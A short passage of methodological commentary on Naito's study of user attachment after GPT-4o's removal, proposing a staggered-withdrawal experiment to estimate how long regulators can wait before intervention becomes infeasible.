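Before a launch, nobody knows whether a change in values will be reversible. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that attachment shortens the time regulators have to act, and proposes measuring the point at which intervention becomes politically or psychologically infeasible. Naito's evidence is 150 posts from the first two days after GPT-4o's removal, which can't show whether that point exists or where it lies. A regulator could look for it by paying a few owners to stop using the technology after three months, others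 after a year and others after three years. If the first group's values return and the last group's do not, the regulator will know roughly how long it can wait.
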